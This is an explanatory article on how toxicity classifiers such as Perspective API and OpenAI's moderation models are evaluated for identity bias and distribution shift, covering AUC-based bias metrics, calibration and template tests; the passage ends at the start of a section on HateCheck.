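# Testing toxicity classifiers for identity bias and distribution shift, and the role of live API traffic

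## What toxicity classifiers do and how they are scored

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores a text, usually from 0 to 1, on how likely people are to judge it abusive, hateful or similarly harmful. News sites, forums and game platforms use these models to sort more comments than their staff could read. AI developers use them to clean training data and to monitor the inputs and outputs of chat assistants.

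Two faults have drawn most of the testing. Identity bias is a systematic difference in scores or errors that follows the group a text mentions, or the group its author belongs to, and not how toxic the text is. Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers built a classifier and the data on which people use it, and accuracy often falls when it occurs. How visible either fault is depends on the test data. Companies that run a classifier as an online service hold test data that outsiders lack: API traffic, the texts that customers send to the service for scoring. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program calls another.)

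### From text to score to action

Perspective API, from Google's unit Jigsaw, is the classifier researchers have studied most. A customer's software sends it a comment and receives a numerical score. The sample comment in Google's *Get started with Perspective API* gets a toxicity score of 0.9. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the conversation. Perspective also scores narrower attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack.

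The model learned toxicity from comments labelled by human raters, who followed a looser rule than the published definition. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026) that the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, while the labelling scheme let raters mark a comment toxic for either reason alone.

To act on a score, the customer must choose a threshold above which a text counts as toxic. Coral, a comment system for news publishers, set its default at 0.8. According to Hartmann and colleagues, researchers have often used 0.7, frequently without reporting it. These thresholds do not carry over to other classifiers. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer describes an image that OpenAI's classifier flagged for violence at a score of only 0.35.

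A score of 0.8 could mean that eight in ten readers would call the comment toxic, or that the comment has an 80% chance of being toxic. The second reading is wrong for Perspective on ordinary comment streams, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a data set that was half toxic and half not.

Platforms differ in what they do with comments that score above the threshold, and Jigsaw (2021) described several examples among its customers. Coral showed commenters a warning before they posted, and in a controlled study with the publisher McClatchy, 40% of users changed their comment in response. The *New York Times* used scores to order its moderators' queue and to approve comments that would probably pass review. The gaming platform FACEIT issued warnings and bans based on the score, and users could appeal to a human.

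The harm from the same error therefore depends on how a site uses the scores. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, imagine a model that scores every comment containing the word "gay" above the threshold. If a site deletes high-scoring comments, people will find it hard to discuss any topic where they would naturally use the word. If the site instead reviews every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" appear sooner and other comments are delayed.

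To filter training data, developers score a large body of text with a toxicity classifier, remove what it flags, and train a language model on the rest. There is usually no author to complain about a score or moderator to overrule it. Of the 241 papers on Perspective that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 29 used it to filter training data and another 61 used it to grade or probe language models.

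*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a two-stage system for chat assistants. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers tuned to miss little, then passes what they flag to a slower reasoning model. A false alarm at the first stage uses extra computing time, while a false alarm on a comment site can get someone's post removed.

### Perspective, OpenAI's endpoint and guard models

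Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 and has always offered it for free. By February 2021, it was handling 500 million requests a day. The service will end within weeks, on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas after February. Researchers who used Perspective's scores as a common measure will then be unable to reproduce them.

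OpenAI released its moderation endpoint in 2022. At launch, it was free for content generated through OpenAI's own API, and OpenAI did not support using it to monitor other traffic. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced the current model, which is based on the language model GPT-4o and also reads images. It returns an overall flag, plus a yes-or-no verdict and a score for each of 13 categories. No category is called toxicity, but the closest are hate, which covers attacks based on traits such as race or religion, and harassment, which covers abuse of anyone else (OpenAI's example is chess players).

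OpenAI says it has calibrated the scores to reflect the real probability of a violation. But in its current documentation, it tells developers to treat the scores as signals rather than automatic blocking decisions, and warns that policies built on them may need recalibration as the model changes.

A guard model is a language model that classifies the inputs or outputs of an AI system against a content policy. Some guard models learn the policy in training. Others are given it as written text along with the content, whereas traditional classifiers, as OpenAI notes, learn it only indirectly from labelled examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models with downloadable weights, takes the policy as text, so a forum can change its rules without retraining the models. OpenAI released the pair in October 2025 and still describes it as a research preview.

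*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave the guard model Shieldstral the full moderation policy for the social network Bluesky and asked it about each post ten times, once for each type of harm. A post counted as safe if all ten scores fell below 0.5. Otherwise, it received the label with the highest score.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning over a policy is slow and compute-intensive at scale. For that reason, some developers have built the policy into the model. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model from the company Reflection that reads no policy at run time and returns 14 category scores in a single pass.

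### The basic measures

If 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic, the prevalence, or share of toxic texts, is 10%. A classifier at some threshold might flag 80 of the toxic comments and 45 of the 900 harmless ones.

- Recall, the share of toxic texts that it flags, is 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- The false positive rate, the share of non-toxic texts that it flags, is 45 out of 900, or 5%.
- Precision, the share of flagged texts that are toxic, is 80 out of 125, or 64%.

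Recall and the false positive rate each look at one class of text only, so a change in prevalence does not by itself move them. Precision mixes the classes. With prevalence $\pi$, recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

The effect is severe at the rates found in live services. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's endpoint, found self-harm content in 0.04% of sampled user prompts. The table shows results for the classifier above, unchanged, on a million texts at three levels of prevalence.

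| Prevalence | Toxic texts | Toxic texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 80,000 | 45,000 | 64% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 49,500 | 14% |
| 0.04% | 400 | 320 | 49,980 | 0.6% |

Each of these figures applies to a single threshold, but AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the toxic comment scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.83.

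AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. In the same example, with comments ranked from highest score to lowest, precision is 1 at the first toxic comment and 2/3 at the second. Averaging the two gives an AUPRC of 0.83, the same as the AUC. If each harmless comment is replaced by ten copies, AUC stays at 0.83 because the share of correctly ordered pairs is the same. But there are now ten harmless comments between the two toxic ones, so precision at the second falls to 2/12 and AUPRC drops to 0.58. For a classifier that guesses at random, AUPRC is roughly equal to the prevalence of toxic comments.

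An AUPRC figure therefore means little without the prevalence of its test set. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports 0.790 for hate and 0.832 for harassment on public data. The same model could score far lower on live traffic, where such content is much rarer, even if it distinguished the two classes just as well.

AUC has the opposite weakness, because it can be high even when most flags for a rare category are false alarms. A single score at a default threshold is not much more reliable. On Reflection's own benchmark, Ovalle and colleagues found that their model and the general-purpose DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had nearly equal F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on harmful requests, at 88.8% and 88.5%. They then set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe requests. Recall was 78.6% for their model and 46.6% for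 DeepSeek's, whose scores cluster near 0 and 1 and so leave little room to adjust the threshold.

### Whose group: the text's or the author's

The standard example of identity bias is the sentence "I am a gay man". Dixon and colleagues, all at Jigsaw, reported that early classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages gave it an unreasonably high toxicity score. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) reports the same problem for the words "gay" and "transgender" in TOXICITY@1, an early Perspective model.

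The cause was in the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. If about 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set that Jigsaw held out from the same source, then nearly six in ten comments containing "gay" were toxic. A model that sees few harmless uses of the word can reduce its training error by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

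Classifiers can also be biased against certain groups of writers, even when the text mentions no group. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and ran them on tweets by users whose language resembled that of mostly black or mostly white American neighbourhoods. One classifier labelled 17% of the black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned ones.

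That comparison is harder to interpret than the gay-man sentence, because nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity and the two groups might really differ in how often they write something offensive. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing only tweets that contained the same keyword. In most cases the gap narrowed but did not disappear. Swapping one group's name for another in a fixed sentence can expose a bias tied to the name, but it cannot detect a penalty on dialect.

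### Kinds of shift, and what API traffic is

The texts themselves may change. Markov and colleagues found that models trained on public data sets did poorly on OpenAI's traffic, and thought the difference in texts was the likely reason. The public data sets held mostly short passages, often from Wikipedia or Twitter, while the texts in OpenAI's traffic were much longer and included prompts with worked examples. This kind of shift can worsen scores on every measure, including AUC, because the classifier may no longer rank the texts properly.

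Prevalence can change without any change in what toxic or harmless texts look like. The classifier then ranks toxic texts above harmless ones as well as it did before, but precision and AUPRC change as in the examples above.

In subpopulation shift, the groups are the same as in training but appear in different proportions. Suppose a classifier flags 17% of one group's posts and 6.5% of another's. On a site where the first group writes a tenth of the posts, it flags about 7.6% of all posts. On a site where that group writes half, it flags about 12%, even though neither the classifier nor the way anyone writes has changed. The average from the first site would therefore understate how often users on the second are flagged.

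What counts as toxic may also change, which affects the labels more than the texts. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), different pools of people rated the same comments. Four-fifths of the raters in the control pool called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did. Written policies also differ. When Ovalle and colleagues checked ten public benchmark sets against Reflection's policy, they discarded about 16% of the items because two AI judges agreed that the original label conflicted with the policy. On such items, a classifier can be marked wrong for correctly following its own policy.

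API traffic differs from a typical public data set in all of these respects. Researchers who build public sets often search for toxic examples so that a classifier has enough to learn from. One of the sets that Davidson and colleagues used began with tweets containing any of seventeen terms that its makers considered hateful. API traffic is not selected this way. It is mostly harmless and includes whatever topics, spellings and languages the customers' users produce. If a comment system scores drafts before publication, the traffic also includes wordings that were never published.

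*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a proprietary test set that Jigsaw built from live requests and had people label afterwards. Customers influenced what the set contained, because it could include only requests sent without the doNotStore setting, which prevented texts from being stored.

Traffic from one service does not represent traffic from another. Perspective's came largely from online forums, while OpenAI's came from people prompting language models. Ovalle and colleagues therefore advise teams to treat the default threshold of 0.5 as a starting point and set their own using a labelled sample of their conversations, because the false positive rate there may differ from the benchmark rate.

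## Measures of identity bias

Most measures of identity bias divide a labelled test set into a subgroup, which is the texts that mention a particular group, and a background, which is all the others. The measures differ in which of these texts they compare and whether they need a threshold, so a classifier can look fair by one measure and badly biased by another.

Eight invented comments, shown here by their scores, are enough to demonstrate this.

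| | Toxic | Non-toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| Subgroup | 0.95, 0.85 | 0.8, 0.3 |

The classifier misorders only one of the 16 possible pairs of a toxic and a non-toxic comment, scoring the harmless subgroup comment at 0.8 above the toxic background comment at 0.7. The overall AUC is therefore high, at 15/16, or 0.94. But at a threshold of 0.75, the classifier flags half of the harmless subgroup comments and none of the harmless background ones.

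### Gaps in error rates

Dixon and colleagues started from equality of odds, a standard that a classifier meets if it has the same false positive rate for every group and also the same false negative rate (the share of toxic texts that it fails to flag). To measure how far a classifier falls short, they took a list $T$ of about 50 identity terms and added up the gaps between the overall rate and the rate for texts containing each term $t$:

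$$\text{False positive equality difference} = \sum_{t \in T} |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t|$$

$$\text{False negative equality difference} = \sum_{t \in T} |\text{FNR} - \text{FNR}_t|$$

At a threshold of 0.75, the overall false positive rate for the eight comments is 0.25 and the subgroup's is 0.5, so the subgroup adds 0.25 to the first sum. A total of zero would mean that every term had the same rate.

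Both sums require a threshold. Dixon and colleagues used each model's equal error rate threshold, where its false positive and false negative rates on a general test set are equal. (For the eight comments, any threshold between 0.7 and 0.8 qualifies.) This makes models with differently scaled scores comparable, but a customer may well use a different threshold.

Because the formula takes absolute values, a group that the classifier flags too rarely adds as much to the total as one that it flags too often by the same amount. The total also grows with the length of the list, so totals from different lists are not comparable. Dixon and colleagues reported a false positive equality difference of 74.13 for their baseline model. With about 50 gaps of at most 1 each, a single model's total could not exceed about 50, so the figure apparently pools the ten copies of the model that they trained.

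Chance alone also produces gaps. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts about every group, and the test set has 100 harmless texts for each of 50 groups. Some groups will show a rate of 3% and others 7%. These differences do not cancel out in the false positive equality difference, which comes to roughly 0.85 even though the classifier treats every group alike. With 25 texts per group, it is about twice that.

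In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed that several common summaries of group gaps exaggerate the gaps in this way, especially when some groups are small. Resampling the data to get a confidence interval does not solve the problem, because resampling adds more noise. They proposed a corrected estimate of the variance between groups. On a standard data set of incomes, the usual methods indicated statistically significant differences between groups, but the corrected estimate did not.

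### Pinned AUC

Many customers use scores to sort comments and never set a threshold, so Dixon and colleagues also wanted a measure based on AUC, which doesn't require one. Computing AUC separately for each group does not work, because it misses bias that raises all of a group's scores. They simulated a model that gives higher scores to comments containing "short", toxic or not, than to comments containing "tall" or "average". Within each of the three sets, the model ranked toxic comments above harmless ones equally well, with an AUC of 0.93. On the combined set the AUC fell to 0.79, which suggests a problem but does not identify the group affected.

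Their solution was to mix each subgroup with a sample of the whole test set. If $D_t$ is the set of comments containing term $t$, $D$ is the full set, and $s$ draws a sample,

$$\text{pinned AUC}_t = \text{AUC}\big(s(D_t) + s(D)\big), \qquad |s(D_t)| = |s(D)|.$$

In the simulation, pinned AUC was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two words. As with error rates, the team summed the gaps between each term's pinned AUC and the overall AUC to get the pinned AUC equality difference.

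Within two years, the same team described the measure's weaknesses in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019). The main one is that pinned AUC depends on how much of each group's text is toxic. Each pair contains a toxic text and a harmless one, and either can come from the subgroup or the background. Pinned AUC is therefore a weighted average of four AUCs, and the mix of texts in the test set determines the weights.

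For the eight comments, pinned AUC is 0.95, slightly higher than the overall AUC, because the one misordered pair carries little weight. If the test set contained nine copies of each toxic subgroup comment, pinned AUC would rise to 0.99, even though the scores would be the same and the classifier would still flag half of the harmless subgroup comments at 0.75.

Dixon and colleagues avoided this problem in their own tests by putting every term into the same set of sentences. In real comments, toxicity rates vary by the group mentioned. In Civil Comments, a set of 1.8 million forum comments that Jigsaw released in 2019, 8% of all comments are toxic, compared with 28% of those that mention gay or lesbian people.

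Pinned AUC's other weakness is that it gives only one number per group, so different kinds of bias can hide each other. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) nevertheless suggests ranking groups by pinned AUC and treating the group with the lowest score as the most affected. This ranking is reliable only if the groups have similar shares of toxic text.

### Five measures that need no threshold

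Jigsaw's replacement, in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, reports the different kinds of pair separately. In the table below, $s$ is the score of a randomly chosen text, the subscripts $g$ and $b$ mean subgroup and background, and $+$ and $-$ mean toxic and non-toxic. Ties count as half.

| Measure | Formula | Value for the eight comments |
|---|---|---|
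| Subgroup AUC | $P(s_g^+ > s_g^-)$ | 1.0 |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | $P(s_b^+ > s_g^-)$ | 0.75 |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | $P(s_g^+ > s_b^-)$ | 1.0 |
| Positive average equality gap | $\tfrac{1}{2} - P(s_b^+ > s_g^+)$ | +0.25 |
| Negative average equality gap | $\tfrac{1}{2} - P(s_b^- > s_g^-)$ | +0.5 |

The subgroup AUC of 1.0 means that, among comments about the group, the classifier scores every toxic comment above every harmless one. BPSN AUC compares harmless comments about the group with toxic comments about other things, and in one of those four pairs the harmless comment scores higher. A low BPSN AUC means that harmless mentions of the group score too high and are likely to become false positives. A low BNSP AUC would mean that toxic comments mentioning the group score too low and are likely to be missed.

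The two average equality gaps compare a subgroup's scores with those of other texts, one among toxic texts and the other among harmless texts, so here the ideal is no separation. They range from −0.5 to 0.5, and a positive value means that the subgroup tends to score higher. The paper also defines the gap as an area between two curves and calls the definitions equivalent, but the area has the opposite sign, so comparing published values requires knowing which formula produced them.

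Average equality gaps can reveal a shift too small to affect the AUCs. In one of Jigsaw's simulations, every subgroup score was slightly too high. Both gaps reached 0.42, but the three AUCs stayed at 0.99 or above because a single threshold could still separate toxic from harmless texts in both parts of the test set. A larger shift lowered BPSN AUC to 0.76. In another simulation, the subgroup's scores were more spread out than the background's but centred on the same points, and all five measures were close to ideal. Jigsaw left users to decide whether such a difference matters in their case.

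Kallus and Zhou (2019) made the same kind of cross-group comparison in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, using data from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. Their model had a slightly higher AUC among black defendants (0.74) than among white ones (0.70). But 81% of the time, it ranked a white defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a black defendant who committed a violent offence. It ranked a black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a white defendant who committed a violent offence 60% of the time. As in the example of the eight comments, the AUCs within each group did not reveal the disadvantage, which here fell on black defendants.

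Subgroup AUC has a further drawback as a measure of bias: it tends to rise whenever a classifier improves overall. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) therefore separates measures that track overall AUC from those that do not, such as the negative average equality gap. A higher subgroup AUC alone may reflect an improvement for everyone, with the difference between groups unchanged.

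### One score for a competition

Five measures for each of many groups are awkward to rank entries by, and Jigsaw's 2019 competition on the data science site Kaggle drew more than 3,000 teams, according to slides published by Data Council. The organisers kept the three AUCs and combined each of them across nine identity groups with a power mean:

$$M_p = \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i^{\,p} \right)^{1/p}, \qquad p = -5,\; N = 9,$$

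where $m_i$ is the AUC for group $i$. The final score gave a weight of one quarter to each of the three power means and one quarter to the overall AUC.

With $p = 1$ this would be an ordinary average, but a negative power gives the lowest values the most influence. If eight groups have a BPSN AUC of 0.95 and one has 0.60, the ordinary average is 0.91 and the power mean is 0.83. Raising the weak group by 0.05 adds 0.034 to the power mean, while the same improvement for a strong group adds only 0.002, so competitors had a reason to work on the groups their models handled worst.

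The incentive was weaker in the final score. If the other three components are all 0.95, the weak group lowers the total only to 0.92. That is a large loss for a team near the top of a leaderboard, but a reader who sees 0.92 would not guess that the classifier ranks harmless mentions of one group only a little better than chance.

Researchers still use these formulas. *MAFIA* (2024) scored debiased language models with the full competition formula, and *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) applied the power means to language models compressed by storing their weights at lower precision.

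The grading code in MLE-bench, an OpenAI benchmark that tests AI agents on past Kaggle competitions, rounds each submitted score to 0 or 1 before computing any AUC. This imposes a fixed threshold of 0.5, although AUC is designed to avoid thresholds. For the eight comments, rounding would lower subgroup AUC from 1.0 to 0.75, because the harmless comment at 0.8 would tie with both toxic ones. Results computed this way are not comparable with AUCs from unrounded scores.

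### Swapping the group named

All of these measures compare different texts, so a gap between groups may partly reflect what people happened to write about each one. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, instead compared each text with copies of itself in which they had replaced the identity term. If $f(x)$ is the score of a text and $\Phi(x)$ is the set of its altered copies,

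$$\text{counterfactual gap}(x) = \frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|} \sum_{x' \in \Phi(x)} |f(x) - f(x')|.$$

The gap for a test set is the average over all texts that contain a term to swap.

Their baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98. The score was 0.46 with "Muslim" in place of "gay", 0.28 with "Jewish", 0.04 with "Christian" and 0.02 with "straight". If these were the only five terms, the gap for the original sentence would be 0.78, the average of the differences 0.52, 0.70, 0.94 and 0.96.

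The formula uses no toxicity labels, so it is easy to apply and independent of raters' biases. But it is based on the assumption that a text and its altered copy deserve the same score, and they may not. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight". Garg and colleagues expected such cases to be rarer among harmless comments, so they reported results for those comments separately. They also measured the gap only on texts of at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words), where a swap is more likely to make sense. Some problem cases remain, because a harmless comment about "black power" can become toxic when the phrase changes to "white power".

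Swapping a single word also doesn't always produce a natural sentence. For example, changing "Christians go to church" to a sentence about Jews requires replacing both "Christians" and "church". *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) extends the method to texts with several identity terms.

A classifier can have a gap of zero and still be wrong. Garg and colleagues tried replacing every identity term on a list with the same placeholder before scoring. This guaranteed a gap of zero for those terms, but "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" then both scored 0.61. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag two harmless sentences instead of one.

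A classifier can have equal error rates across groups and a large counterfactual gap, or a small gap and unequal error rates. If two identity terms never occur in the same kind of sentence, a classifier could judge every real comment correctly and still change its score whenever a tester swapped one term for the other. It could also give both versions of every sentence the same score but make most of its mistakes on the kinds of sentences in which one of the groups usually appears.

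### With or without a threshold

Jigsaw argued for threshold-free measures because its customers set their own thresholds, and that choice can drastically change how biased a classifier appears. In the example of eight comments, the classifier flags both harmless subgroup comments at a threshold of 0.25, one at 0.75, and neither at 0.82. It flags no harmless background comments at any of these thresholds, so a developer who tested false positives only at 0.82 would find no bias.

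A site that removes comments does so at one threshold, and only the errors at that threshold affect its users. Google's *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (2020) therefore recommends comparing false positive rates across groups, so that the classifier is no more likely to remove safe comments from one group than from another.

AUC measures can miss this difference. Suppose a second subgroup's harmless comments score 0.72 and 0.3 instead of 0.8 and 0.3. Its BPSN AUC is also 0.75, because one of its comments still outranks the toxic background comment at 0.7. But at a threshold of 0.75, the classifier flags none of its harmless comments, compared with half of the first subgroup's. In *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020) argued more generally that because an AUC summarizes a whole curve in one number, two groups can have equal AUCs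 but very different error rates at a particular point. They proposed requiring similar error rates at chosen points along the curve, such as those with low false positive rates, where a cautious user would operate.

A model can improve on BPSN AUC and still give high toxicity scores to many more harmless comments. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained the small language model DistilBERT on Civil Comments with and without extra weight on comments from rarer groups. For comments mentioning white people, the extra weight raised BPSN AUC from 0.78 to 0.88, but it also raised the share of harmless comments scoring above 0.9 from 0.5% to 10.4%. The scores of most harmless comments moved towards 0, which improved the ranking, while the scores of a minority moved close to 1. A site that deletes comments scoring above 0.9 would have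 made its bias problem much worse by choosing the model with the better BPSN AUC.

This is a reason to report error rates alongside AUC, rather than to abandon AUC. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) replies to critics who seemed to want AUC dropped from high-stakes prediction, in places in favour of plain accuracy, and warns that using accuracy instead could leave people worse off. Accuracy is particularly unhelpful for toxicity, because a classifier that flags nothing is 92% accurate if 8% of comments are toxic, as in Civil Comments.

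Some researchers report both kinds of measure. For example, *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* (2023) reports gaps in false positive rate, recall and AUC. The choice of what to compare still matters. If the AUC gap is the difference between the AUCs within two groups, it is zero for the eight comments, because the subgroup and the background each have an AUC of 1.0. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, 2021) reviewed 146 papers on social bias in language technology and fitted their measures into three general formulas. Differences in the settings of those formulas systematically explained why the measures gave different results.

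The AUC measures are a reasonable first screen for a service such as Perspective, whose developers cannot know every customer's threshold. A customer who has a threshold learns more from each group's false positive rate and recall at that threshold, if each group has enough texts.

### Calibration by group

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 80% of the texts scoring 0.8 are toxic. Calibration by group requires this to hold for each group separately. Kallus and Zhou write the condition, for a toxicity label $Y$, score $R$ and groups $a$ and $b$, as

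$$P(Y = 1 \mid R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 \mid R = r, A = b) = r.$$

None of the AUC measures can test calibration, which is how closely a classifier's scores match the observed frequencies of toxic texts. If every score in a calibrated classifier is halved, the scores no longer match those frequencies, but every AUC stays the same because the order of the texts hasn't changed.

Calibration by group can also conflict with equal error rates. Suppose a classifier gives only two scores, 0.05 and 0.8, and both are perfectly calibrated for two groups of 1,000 comments each.

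| | Comments scoring 0.8 | Comments scoring 0.05 | Share toxic | False positive rate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 40 (32 toxic) | 960 (48 toxic) | 8% | 0.9% |
| Subgroup | 300 (240 toxic) | 700 (35 toxic) | 27.5% | 8.3% |

The classifier flags harmless comments in the subgroup more than nine times as often as in the background, although a score of 0.8 means the same thing in both. This is one case of a general result that Kallus and Zhou cite from earlier work. When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, an imperfect classifier usually cannot have both equal false positive rates across groups and scores that mean the same thing in each group.

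Choosing between them is partly a moral question. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) defends applying a single threshold to accurate risk scores, because this judges everyone by the same standard. By that reasoning, the classifier above is fair. The argument for equal false positive rates seems stronger for comment moderation than for uses such as lending. Comments that mention a group may be toxic more often because other people attack the group. With unequal false positive rates, people who mention the group harmlessly are then wrongly flagged more often because of those attacks.

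Surana's results suggest that classifiers can be poorly calibrated for some groups even when they look well calibrated overall. He measured expected calibration error, the average distance between what the scores predict and what the labels show, with scores sorted into 15 bins. For the model with standard training, the error was 0.013 overall and 0.010 for the background, but ranged from 0.039 to 0.144 across the eight identity groups.

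Part of that difference is probably noise. Only 83 test comments, fewer than six per bin, mentioned Jewish people, the group with the highest error. Calibration error adds up absolute differences, so small samples inflate it, as they do the equality differences. All eight of Surana's estimated gaps also lie in the lower half of their bootstrap intervals, as expected if resampling added the upward bias that Lum and colleagues describe.

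This problem affects comparisons between models on the same comments less. For comments mentioning white people, the gap in calibration error between subgroup and background rose from 0.08 with standard training to 0.23 with the extra weighting that had improved BPSN AUC. A third training method, which concentrated on whichever group the model was handling worst, left no statistically significant calibration gap for any group, because it raised the background's own error from 0.010 to 0.118.

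## Tests built from templates and hand-written sentences

Real comments that mention small groups are often too scarce for reliable estimates, as with Surana's calibration results. Testers who write their own sentences can produce as many as they need for every group and decide in advance which ones are toxic. Some use templates, which are sentence patterns that a program fills with different words. Others write whole sentences by hand to cover situations that classifiers tend to get wrong.

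### How a template test is made

A template has one or more slots and a list of words for each slot. For example, the invented pattern "[Identity] people are [adjective]" produces 1,000 sentences from 50 identity terms, ten friendly adjectives and ten abusive ones. Half of the sentences are toxic. Nobody has to label them individually, because the adjective determines the label. "Buddhist people are kind" is harmless, while "Buddhist people are disgusting" is toxic.

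Every term appears in the same sentences, so a difference between two terms' scores cannot come from topic or length, as it can in real comments. Half of each term's sentences are toxic, so the term does not predict the label, and any weight a classifier gives it is a mistake. If the weight is large enough, harmless sentences about one group score higher than toxic sentences about others, which lowers BPSN AUC.

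### TOXICITY@1 and TOXICITY@6

Jigsaw's English test set contains 77,000 sentences built from 50 identity terms, or about 1,540 per term. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* used it to compare TOXICITY@1, Perspective's first toxicity model, with TOXICITY@6, the latest version in 2019. Before training TOXICITY@6, Jigsaw had added harmless comments containing certain identity words, so that those words no longer appeared mostly in abuse.

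The table shows results for six of the terms. A positive average equality gap means harmless sentences with the term tend to score higher than other harmless sentences.

| Term | BPSN AUC, TOXICITY@1 | BPSN AUC, TOXICITY@6 | Negative average equality gap, TOXICITY@1 | Negative average equality gap, TOXICITY@6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | +0.50 | +0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | +0.48 | +0.47 |
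| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | +0.47 | +0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | +0.41 | +0.32 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.0 | +0.26 | +0.32 |
| straight | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

The BPSN AUC of 0.43 for "homosexual" is worse than the 0.5 that random scores would give. In 57% of pairs of a harmless sentence containing the word and a toxic sentence about another group, TOXICITY@1 gave the harmless one the higher score. At some thresholds, the model therefore flagged a larger share of the harmless sentences with "homosexual" than of the toxic sentences with other terms.

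Among sentences containing "homosexual", the model still almost always scored the toxic ones above the harmless ones (subgroup AUC 0.98). But the word alone usually raised the score by more than an insult did in a sentence about someone else.

The extra training data largely fixed the ranking of harmless sentences against toxic ones but barely changed the average equality gaps. The gap grew slightly for "black", for which Jigsaw had added no harmless comments. The gap of 0.47 for "gay" in TOXICITY@6 means that a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a harmless sentence with another term in 97% of pairs. Such a gap matters less to a site that deletes only high-scoring comments than to one that sends comments to moderators in order of score.

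### Templates in other languages

English templates are easy to fill because most English words keep the same form regardless of the words around them. In a language such as Polish, the rest of the sentence may have to agree with the inserted word in gender or case. For a multilingual version of the test, Lees and colleagues had native speakers write the templates in each of 12 languages. These templates produced about 2 million sentences, half of them toxic.

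The test used the smaller of the two new models, which has 102 million parameters. In December 2021, Jigsaw deployed the larger one, which has 268 million, for ten new languages, so the results are for a closely related model, not the deployed classifier.

Most of the AUC values were above 0.7, which Lees and colleagues considered strong. That judgment seems generous for sentences designed to be clearly toxic or clearly harmless. At a BPSN AUC of 0.7, a harmless sentence about the group gets a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence about another group three times in ten. On the English set, the lowest BPSN AUC that Jigsaw reported for TOXICITY@6 was 0.84.

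The model did worst on the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", 동성애자 and 同性愛者. Its BPSN AUC for each was 0.5 or less, no better than chance. Lees and colleagues concluded that the model associated the words with toxicity and needed further work. Jigsaw had found and mostly fixed the same fault in English years earlier, which suggests that each language needs its own fix.

The published charts list each term with its English equivalent and omit terms that have none, so they don't cover groups that matter in one country but have no common English name.

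### HateCheck

Unlike identity templates, which name different groups in otherwise simple sentences, functional tests vary the kind of sentence and have a separate set of cases for each behaviour a classifier should get right. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) illustrates this with "I hate women" and "I hate pizza". A classifier that reacts to the word "hate" will flag both, although only the first is hateful.

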